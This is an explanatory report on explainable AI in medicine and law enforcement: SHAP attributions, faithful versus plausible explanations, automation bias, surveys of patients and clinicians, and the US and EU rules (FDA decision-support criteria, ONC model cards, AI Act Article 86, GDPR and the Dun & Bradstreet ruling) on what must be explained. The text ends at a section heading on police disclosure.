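# Explanations of AI decisions in medicine and law enforcement: why they are demanded, and how they reveal where a model will fail

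## What counts as an explanation of a model's answer, and who asks for one?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to give people the reasons behind a model's output. A model here is a program that turns information about a case into an answer, such as a chest X-ray into "pneumonia likely", or a still from a shop camera into a list of possible names. An explanation is an account of why the model gave an answer, either for one case or for its behaviour as a whole. Doctors, patients, courts and police forces ask for explanations because a wrong answer can injure someone or put them in a cell. Engineers also use explanations to predict errors. If a model relies on something that a human expert would ignore, that difference may show which cases the model will get wrong outside the laboratory.

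### Why a learned model does not show its reasons

Older decision software follows rules that a person wrote. A hospital programmer might enter "alert the nurse if systolic blood pressure falls below 90", and anyone who wonders why the alarm went off can read that rule. A learned model has no such rule to read. Its developer collects past cases with known outcomes, such as ten thousand patients and the number of days each of them stayed, and picks a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure runs a case through the formula, compares the result with the actual outcome, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the formula predicts well, but nobody chose the final weights or assigned a meaning to any of them.

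In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, borrowed a colleague's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". He meant generative AI, the kind that writes text, but the description also fits a hospital's prediction model. This opacity differs from secrecy. If a supplier keeps its model's weights confidential, a court order can overcome that, but even a developer who can see every weight cannot say why the patient in bed 12 got "nine days".

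Some learned models escape the problem because their form is simple. Take a score that adds up three inputs:

score = w₁ × age + w₂ × heart rate + w₃ × infection (1 if present, 0 if not)

Each weight is the amount the score rises when that input rises by one unit. A weighted sum like this is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read its whole rule directly. A deep neural network feeds such sums into further sums over many layers, with a non-linear step between them. The effect of heart rate then depends on all the other inputs, so no single weight measures it. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) lists neural networks among the models that clinicians find hard to interpret, along with random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which combine the results of many small decision trees.

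For models of that kind, developers use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the unreadable model has given its answer. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a tool, still under development, that helps a coordinator decide which patients can move to another ward when an intensive care unit fills up. A neural network trained on patient records from 2017 to 2024 predicts, among other things, how many more days each patient will need. A second method, SHAP, then marks the five inputs that mattered most to the prediction, hour by hour, with colours showing whether each one raised or lowered the estimate.

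SHAP explains a prediction by dividing the gap between it and the network's average prediction among the inputs. Suppose the network predicts a nine-day stay for a patient, and its average prediction is five days. SHAP might attribute three extra days to ventilation, two extra days to an infection, and one fewer to a steady heart rate. The shares always add up to the gap, which here is four days. Ventilation's share means that the network raised its estimate by three days because of ventilation, but it doesn't show whether ventilation actually prolongs a stay.

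### When an explanation sounds right and is wrong

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model relied on, and plausible if it sounds right to a person. For example, a detective might read that face-recognition software matched a suspect by the shape of the jaw. This is plausible because people recognise each other by such features. But if the software matched the two photographs because they were taken from the same angle, the explanation is unfaithful, and the detective cannot discover this by rereading it.

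The US National Institute of Standards and Technology separated the two demands in a draft of August 2020. As the law firm Hunton (2020) summarised it, an explanation should be "meaningful", or understandable to the individual user, and have "explanation accuracy", which means that it correctly reflects how the system produced its output. An explanation can meet either requirement and fail the other. A doctor would probably find "The model relied on the typeface of the ward label" absurd, but if that explanation is accurate, it is more useful to the developer than a medically sound one that doesn't reflect how the model produced its answer.

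A plausible explanation can be dangerous when the advice it supports is wrong. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. For example, a tired doctor might see "no fracture", glance at the neat outline the software has drawn around the bone, and send the patient home. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for cases in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust incorrect advice.

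A failure of generalisation is a drop in accuracy when a model is used on cases unlike those used to train and test it. For example, a police force might buy a number-plate reader that did very well on daytime footage and find that it misreads plates on wet nights. Often the cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. For instance, doctors at a clinic might order a certain blood test only when they already suspect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A model can then learn to predict sepsis from the order slip. It will look excellent until the clinic starts ordering the test for everybody. The usual accuracy figure won't reveal the problem before then, because the test data reflect the same ordering habit.

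Model documentation describes how a developer built and tested a model and what its limits are. For face-recognition software, it might list the number of test photographs, the mix of ages and skin tones in them, and the rate of false matches. A custody sergeant could learn from it how often the software makes mistakes, but not why the software picked out the man in the interview room.

### Who asks, and what the answer is for

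People who ask "why did it say that?" have different decisions in front of them, and the useful reply depends on the decision.

| Who asks | What they have to decide | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician or officer at the screen | Whether to override this answer | A few items, readable in seconds, to set against what they can see for themselves |
| Patient or suspect | Whether to contest the decision, and on what ground | The personal facts that the model used, and which of them would have changed the result |
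| Judge | How much weight the output deserves as evidence | Error rates in conditions like those of the case, and enough access for an opposing expert to test the method |
| Hospital or police force that is buying | Whether to buy, and for which uses | Results on people like its own patients or residents, and terms of liability |
| Regulator | Whether to let the product be sold | Model documentation, with known limits and plans for monitoring |
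| Developer | What to repair | A faithful account across many cases, absurd reasons included |

Hummel and colleagues drew up a comparable list for the intensive-care tool, after a workshop and interviews with clinicians. The developers wanted reliability and performance. Hospital management wanted clinicians to accept the tool and the law to be satisfied, and patients needed decisions that were correct and fair. Interpretability appeared in the clinicians' row alone. The coloured chart of five inputs suits that row and does little for the others. Fairness, for one, is a matter of how the tool treats groups of patients, and no chart of a single patient can reveal it. (European law, meanwhile, places its duties mainly on the companies that supply such systems and the organisations that deploy them, and has little to say about what the clinician at the bedside needs.)

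*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes a faithful explanation, whose cited facts support the current answer, from a valid counterfactual, which identifies a realistic change that would make a different answer more appropriate. A model may do well on one and badly on the other. Counterfactuals are particularly useful to someone who wants to contest a decision. A suspect's lawyer who reads "Without the 2019 arrest your risk score would have been medium" knows exactly which record to check. A November 2026 news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, describes a clinical scenario study with a similar result. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal explanations, but the patient side was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Satisfaction in a scenario is weak evidence about what would help a real patient, though it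 fits the difference in what the two groups have to do.

The right amount of detail varies even within one profession. A children's nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) saw less need for a complex explanation when software allocates a bed than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that might be chronic lung disease. A senior colleague thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did, but only two interviewees raised the point about experience, so it is only suggestive. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which lay participants who received explanations with skin diagnoses showed greater automation bias, while experienced physicians resisted incorrect advice better. If that holds generally, the people who most want explanations are also the most easily misled by them.

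### What patients and the public say they want

Clinicians are unsure whether patients want an explanation at all. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025) reports clinicians' views on software that reads electrocardiograms. Most remarked that patients never see the trace. They thought patients wanted an accurate system and a person who is accountable for the outcome.

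Whether patients and the public prefer an explainable system depends on the question they are asked. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. 70.2% chose a system with "a high degree of accuracy" and a comprehensible decision path over one with "a higher accuracy" but no such path. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) found nearly the reverse with two citizens' juries in England. In February 2019, 36 members of the public spent five days hearing expert witnesses and then chose among three systems: one below human accuracy with a full explanation, one at human accuracy with a partial explanation, and one above human accuracy with none. The unexplained system was chosen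 by 86% for diagnosing stroke and by 92% for matching donated kidneys. One group in Coventry compared a kidney to a lottery win, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Busch and colleagues did not specify how much accuracy a patient would give up for an explanation, and their respondents filled in a form in a waiting room. The jurors knew that an explanation would mean fewer correct diagnoses, because the organisers had set the accuracy levels to force that choice. Real systems need not impose this trade-off. A dermatology survey cited in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* supports Busch and colleagues' result, with patients giving explainability a weight of 26.6% in their preferences and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%.

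The same jurors voted differently in the criminal justice scenario. Only 22% wanted the most accurate, unexplained system, 42% wanted the least accurate one with its full explanation, and 47% called an explanation "very important" for the individual. Across the scenarios outside healthcare, jurors who favoured explanations said explanations could help people learn and improve their prospects, and help humans find and correct bias. Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country, but the gap is large for a comparison within one group of people.

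Much of what the public wants is easier to provide than an explanation. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) found that 72% think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them if it is using AI in their care. A provider could do that with one sentence in an appointment letter.

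### What customers say and what they sign

Amodei argues that opacity holds back sales. He writes that AI systems go unused in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set the limits of their behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. He calls opacity "literally a legal blocker" in some fields, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions. He adds that Anthropic will try to use interpretability (in his sense, the study of a model's inner workings) as a commercial advantage in industries that especially value explanations. He offers no survey and names no lost customer, so I would read the essay as evidence of what one seller expects. In the mortgage example, a statute created the demand. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as van der Veer and colleagues note, requires creditors to give specific reasons when they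 refuse a loan, so banks must provide explanations even if they have no interest in them.

Doctors are already adopting AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians had brought at least one use of AI into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. Most of that use is for summaries and paperwork, while 17% of physicians used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% two years before. This pattern roughly fits Amodei's account, although paperwork is also easier to automate. Distrust does not keep clinicians from using AI. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, in which 49% used AI tools at work and 37% thought such tools trustworthy.

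When asked directly about explanations, 88% of the 33 physicians surveyed in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. The American Medical Association asked doctors a broader question, about 21 attributes that might help them adopt a tool. In that survey, 88% wanted a trusted body to validate safety and efficacy, and 86% wanted assurances of privacy. The other top requirements the association names are a channel for reporting problems, coverage under ordinary malpractice insurance and a smooth fit with the electronic record, but not reasons for individual answers. A majority rated all but two of the 21 attributes important, so a high percentage for any one of them, or for explanations in a survey that asks about little else, is weak evidence that doctors prioritize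 it.

These doctors use AI, but often someone else buys it. Of those surveyed, 55% wanted the practice to consult them about AI, and 30% wanted responsibility for introducing it. If Hummel and colleagues are right about what hospital managers want, managers care about explanations indirectly, because clinicians may refuse a tool without them or a regulator may ask for them. A contractual requirement would be firmer. It could oblige the supplier to display the main inputs behind each answer, or let the hospital reject the product if those inputs aren't the ones the model relied on. None of these surveys looked at contracts, and people who ask for explanations on a questionnaire may no longer want them if they raise the price. The surveys also didn't cover police forces as customers; the jurors who cared so much about explanations in criminal justice were neither buying the system nor being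 judged by it. There is good evidence that people in medicine want explanations, but these surveys don't show whether that decides purchases. Tender documents could show this, if someone counted how often a supplier lost a sale for lack of an explanation.

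## What must a medical AI system explain, and to whom?

In the United States, a company that sells decision support software to hospitals has a commercial reason to explain it, because a good enough explanation can keep the product out of medical-device regulation. Decision support software helps a clinician choose a diagnosis or treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and makers of all but the least risky kinds normally have to satisfy the agency before selling them. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without that step.

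European law offers no such exchange. It imposes duties on suppliers and hospitals, and it also gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. That right usually doesn't cover decisions that involve a doctor.

### The four American criteria

To stay outside the definition of a device, software must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In plain terms:

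1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring instrument.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

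The criteria are binding law. The FDA interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document that it issued on 6 January and replaced with a lightly corrected version on 29 January. "Should" in the document marks a recommendation, and a company may satisfy the statute in another way.

Criteria 1 and 2 sort software by its inputs. Medical information includes a radiologist's written report of a suspicious lesion and a single blood glucose result from the laboratory. The mammogram itself is an image, and a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns, and a programmer might not guess where its examples put the line. Five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable heart monitor count as a pattern, but a lung patient's average number of steps per day does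 not.

Criterion 3 covers who receives the advice and what form it takes. Software that advises patients or their caregivers is a device, however clear its explanations are, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. Software also fails the criterion if it issues one specific directive where a clinician would expect a list of options. The FDA softened this second point in January 2026, and does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's 2022 guidance had drawn criticism.

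### What the clinician should be able to see

For criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician:

- the purpose of the product, its intended users and its intended patients;
- the medical information that the software needs, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good its quality must be;
- a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach (an expert panel, say, or machine learning), the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
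- relevant facts about the patient in question, including anything the software does not know, such as a missing or corrupted input.

Most of this is model documentation, which a developer can write once and ship with the product. Only the last item changes from patient to patient. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. It wants adequate background in plain language "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary", with the most decision-relevant information first so that clinicians aren't overwhelmed by the rest.

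Two of the FDA's examples describe nearly the same program, but the FDA classifies only the second as a device, solely because it lacks the explanation that the first provides. The first program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It gives the clinician the full reports, a short note on the strength of each study, and a list of the studies that most closely matched the patient. The second ranks approved treatments for depression, also from a database of studies, but does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches.

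A further example concerns a learned model. It reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammography report, and suggests follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling covers its purpose, users and outputs. The FDA would still treat it as a device, for three reasons:

- The clinician cannot tell which items in the record or the radiologist's report the software considers.
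- The labelling gives no details on whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or on how the cases divided by site, breast density or ethnicity. A clinician therefore cannot judge whether the results will generalise.
- Nothing tells the clinician which key variables influenced the recommendations.

The last of these comes closest to a demand for a list of inputs like the one SHAP produces. But the FDA doesn't recommend testing whether such a list is faithful. It says only that developers may sometimes need usability testing, which can show at most that clinicians understand the list.

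### Why urgent uses do not qualify

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the FDA's criterion 4 because a health care professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the advice. The FDA adds that urgency worsens automation bias. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it works only from ordinary medical records and lists every input behind the alert.

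In the 2022 guidance, urgency counted against software under criterion 3. As the National Law Review explains, the FDA has since removed most of that language and told companies that it will weigh the urgency of a decision, along with the level of automation, under criterion 4. The sepsis alarm's status stays the same, but the reason for it has changed. Urgency now matters because it stops a clinician from checking the advice. A few of the FDA's contrasts show how small a change in a product can alter its position:

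| Software the FDA does not intend to regulate as a device, if it meets the other criteria | A close relative that remains a device | The difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours from the same inputs | Urgency |
| Drafts a summary and a proposed diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Derives the findings from the image itself | Type of input |
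| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests a pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Ranks cancer drugs and identifies the closest studies | Ranks depression treatments without identifying them | Explanation |

### Software that no explanation can exempt

Explanation determines whether software is a device only if the software passes the other three criteria, and much of the best-known medical AI fails the first. A program that highlights abnormalities in a scan and grades their severity is a device because it analyses an image. So is one that only offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses for something visible in a picture. Adding a saliency map, a written justification and a library of similar cases would not change the legal status of either program.

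In the United States, companies have the strongest legal incentive to explain the recommendations of decision support software when no FDA reviewer has to examine that software before it goes on sale. If a company describes its validation study too favourably, the clinician has to notice. When a device needs FDA authorisation, a reviewer sees the evidence before it goes on sale, but the clinician who uses it may get less explanation of each answer.

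The binding rules for authorised devices concern labelling. The FDA defines required labelling to include either the labelling it approved or adequate directions for use and other compulsory information, depending on the device's route to market. It has written more detailed conditions for some types of device into federal regulations. For example, the regulation for software that directs a clinician's attention to suspicious parts of a radiology image (21 CFR 892.2070) requires labelling that describes the intended patients, the inputs and outputs, and the methods, data and results of the performance tests. This again documents the model, so a maker can comply without explaining why the software marked a particular part of a scan.

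In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested that labelling go beyond these rules and also cover the development data, the known limitations and how AI contributes to the device's purpose. It offered a "model card", a short standard summary of a model, as one possible format. The draft is not binding, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, though it may face questions from a reviewer.

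### The rise and removal of the model card rule

For about two years another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), required documentation of predictive tools whether or not they were devices. ONC certifies electronic health record systems, the software in which hospitals keep patient files. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays providers less if they do not use a certified system. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products, according to the National Law Review, so a condition of certification affects most providers.

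ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, set such a condition. A developer that supplied a predictive tool as part of a certified record system had to provide 31 "source attributes" for it by the start of 2025, including the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warned against, the steps taken to make it fair, and the results of any test on outside data. *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from HIMSS, a professional society for health information technology, lists further duties: developers had to let selected users add to the attributes or revise them, and had to disclose publicly how they managed the risks of their predictive tools. The risks they had to analyse included poor intelligibility.

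The rule's requirement to fill in the attributes covered only tools "supplied as part of certified health IT", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). If a hospital built its own sepsis model or bought one from another company, the record system had to have a place for the information, but nobody necessarily had to enter any. The information was for professional users, and patients had no right to see it.

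In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the requirement. Its proposal, HTI-5, was to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

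The HTI-5 proposed rule drew more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association supported much of the deregulation but asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion in its current form. Other companies produce the paperwork required by that criterion, and hospitals receive it. The California Attorney General (2026) also objected, comparing the attributes to a nutrition label in a letter of 27 February.

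ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December, removes 14 criteria instead of the 34 the agency had proposed to remove, but it still removes the model card requirement. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule ends all source-attribute requirements, both for predictive tools and for tools that apply published evidence, as well as the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. It also ends the annual review of that documentation, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The requirement to let users send feedback remains, but only for evidence-based tools.

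According to the National Law Review, ONC's stated reasoning in the final rule starts from developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Those reports may well be true, and they are some evidence that the earlier requirement did little at the bedside. But a 31-item form is mainly useful to the hospital committee that decides whether to buy or switch on a tool, rather than to ward doctors, and a count of clinicians who open the form does not measure that use. The developers who reported the lack of interest also bore the cost of the form.

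ONC also argued, for its cuts in general, that the market will keep supplying functions that are already widely adopted. This is plausible for the family history field, which has been in these systems for years. It is less plausible for model cards, which developers had to provide for less than two years and which, according to ONC itself, their customers seldom read.

From 28 December 2026, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract. Commenters warned that developers could bring functions back as premium features. ONC replied that customers were probably paying for them already and might now see the price separately. It also assumed that developers would invest their savings in new technology rather than cut prices. A large hospital network can probably insist on documentation, but a rural clinic with one possible supplier has less bargaining power.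 For tools outside device regulation, the FDA's fourth criterion will then be the main federal incentive to disclose how a model works, and it applies only to companies that want to rely on the exemption.

### The EU's AI Act and the gap in Article 86

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or because of what people use it for. Annex I lists the product laws, including the regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (laboratory tests on samples such as blood). AI in such a product is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product before sale, as it must for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III lists the uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

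Article 13 applies to both groups. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". For a medical device the deployer is the hospital or the doctor's practice. The provider must also supply instructions that cover:

- the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could make it unsafe;
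- its performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate;
- any technical means by which the system can help explain its output, where applicable;
- the measures that allow people to oversee it.

"Where applicable" weakens the third item considerably. The instructions must describe a system's ability to produce explanations if it has one, but the wording does not clearly oblige the provider to add one. A regulator could still argue that an output nobody can interpret breaches the general duty.

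Article 14 requires human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid but does not prescribe any particular kind of explanation. These requirements all serve the overseer, and neither article gives patients anything directly.

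Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision and of the decision's main elements. On a quick reading, this covers a patient harmed by a diagnostic model, since the model is high-risk and the harm is to health.

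Article 86 covers only high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", and medical devices are high-risk through Annex I. An AI system that reads mammograms therefore falls under Articles 13 and 14, but the patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them also covers only Annex III systems.

Annex III does list some health-related systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, and those that sort emergency calls or triage patients in emergency care. A triage tool could also be a medical device, and Article 86 would then apply because the tool is listed in Annex III. So a patient may be entitled to know why software placed her behind someone else in the queue, but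 not why other software missed her tumour. This difference looks more like a side effect of the Act's structure, which leaves products largely to the existing product laws, than a judgement about patients.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027, but the EU postponed both dates with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies in the meantime, because it is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties. But it depends on a classification made in that chapter, so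 a hospital would have a good argument for waiting until December 2027 to comply.

Medical devices could also be removed from this part of the Act before its rules apply to them. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate revision of the device regulations that would move medical devices to another section of Annex I, where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. If legislators accept the change, requirements of this kind would apply to medical devices only through device law. That law already obliges manufacturers to provide instructions that state a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks, but it does not require them to give reasons for individual outputs.

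### The right to an explanation under data protection law

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives individuals a right to an explanation that does not depend on these lists. Its reach depends on how much of the decision was automated. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

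The conditions are stricter for health data. An automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under the law, and only with suitable safeguards.

Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, it must also tell the person the significance and expected consequences for them, and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was unclear for years how much that phrase required, until the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled on it in February 2025.

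In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked the agency why, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it supplied a score that showed very good credit standing. The explanation was readable and reassuring, but it could not account for the refusal.

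A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the agency would have to disclose. He listed the mathematical formula, the value that CK received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. He also included a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

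The CJEU held that CK has a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The organisation that controls the data must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in language she can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision, however complex the system is. For a credit profile, the court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

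The word "actually" in that judgment makes faithfulness a legal requirement, whereas the FDA's recommendations mostly concern whether a clinician can use what they see. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the procedure that produced the result on which the operator acted, including why that result differed from the favorable score. The judgment does not give a way to check the explanation. The court confirmed that people can verify the personal data that went in, but it did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores. If the explanation is a SHAP chart, the recipient has no direct way to find out whether the chart is right. A data protection authority might be able to find out, since the GDPR allows it to demand all the information it needs for its work.

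Companies often respond to such requests by claiming trade secrecy, as Dun & Bradstreet did. The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when a business secret was at stake. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

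The harder question for medicine is whether a decision is automated at all. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* describes an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. This may apply even when a person at that company formally makes the final decision. By analogy, if a hospital refuses treatment to everyone below a certain score and the doctor only passes on the result, the score could count as the decision. It probably would not if the doctor examined the patient and treated the score as one finding among several. Both judgments concerned credit, so how much a doctor must contribute for a decision not to count as automated is still open to argument.

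### What a patient could obtain today

Suppose software reads a woman's mammogram and rates it low-risk. A radiologist looks at the image and the rating and agrees, so the hospital does not call her back. A year later another clinic finds a tumour, and she wants to know what the software relied on.

In the United States, none of the federal rules described here entitles her to an answer. Because the software analyses an image, it is a device, and its maker must provide labelling to the clinician but nothing directly to her. She may find a summary of the device's test results in the FDA's public database. Under federal health-privacy law she can obtain her own records, which should include the rating if the hospital used it to make decisions about her care. If the software had used only her written record, her doctor might have received an explanation under criterion 4 and could have passed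 it on, but she could not have demanded it. Even before the ONC model card was removed, she would have seen it only if someone at the hospital had chosen to show it to her.

In the EU she can ask the hospital for the personal data it holds about her, including the rating, and have errors corrected. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act will not apply to the device before August 2028, and Article 86 will not apply to it even then. Because of the radiologist's review, Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply either, so the hospital would have no duty to explain the logic behind the rating, though it may choose to.

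Her position would be much stronger if the screening programme had let the software clear low-risk images without a radiologist. She could then demand an account of the procedure actually applied to her data, and the maker's trade secrets would go to a court or authority to be weighed against her right to that account. The account might still not satisfy her. The counterfactual that the CJEU had in mind works well for a credit profile, because a customer can understand "with two more years at the same address you would have passed". A mammogram has millions of pixels, and she could hardly use a list of the ones that would have had to be brighter to change the result.

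## What must police and prosecutors disclose about a model used against someone?

The state may search a suspect's home or imprison him partly because of a model's answer, so it has to justify itself in a way that a hospital does not. A patient and her hospital both want the right diagnosis, and she can often ask another clinic if she doubts it. A suspect did not choose the software that picked him out, and he faces a prosecutor who is trying to prove its answer right. He also has a right that patients lack, to test the evidence in front of a judge. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, which includes evidence that only weakens a prosecution witness's credibility.

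Police also have a reason for secrecy that hospitals lack. A smuggler who knew which booking patterns trigger a border check would avoid them. Like Dun & Bradstreet, the companies that sell to police claim trade secrets.

A defence lawyer who wants to test a model can ask for three different things:

- **Source code**, the instructions that programmers wrote. An expert can use it to check whether the program does what its maker claims.
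- **Error rates**, which show how often the program is wrong on a given kind of case.
- **Reasons for one result**, which show what led the program to this answer about this person.

None of these can replace the others. Software with faultless code may still confuse faces in dim light, and a defendant can't tell from a 2% error rate whether the software was wrong about him. Source code is also less informative for a learned model than for a conventional program. What a neural network has learned is stored in its weights, and the code that runs it looks much the same whatever those weights are. An expert would need the weights too, or a working copy of the software to experiment on.

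### What European police law leaves out

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, governs how police, prosecutors and prisons handle personal data in criminal matters. Its Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. Such decisions may rely on sensitive data, such as biometric data or ethnic origin, only with suitable protections. Article 11 also bans profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of such data.

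The Directive gives people less right to an explanation than the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, CK, the refused phone customer, could demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in her credit assessment. The Directive's right of access covers the personal data, their origin, the purpose of using them and who has received them, but not the logic. Its non-binding preamble lists an explanation of the decision among the suitable safeguards, so a national parliament could require one and a court might interpret the law as requiring one. Countries may also restrict access to the personal data, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf.

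Article 11, like the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, covers only decisions that are solely automated. If a detective compares two photographs before arresting the man the software suggested, the decision is probably not solely automated. The SCHUFA ruling might support a different reading, because it treated a score as a decision when a company drew strongly on it, but that case was about credit and the GDPR.

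### Why the EU's highest court ruled out self-learning passenger checks

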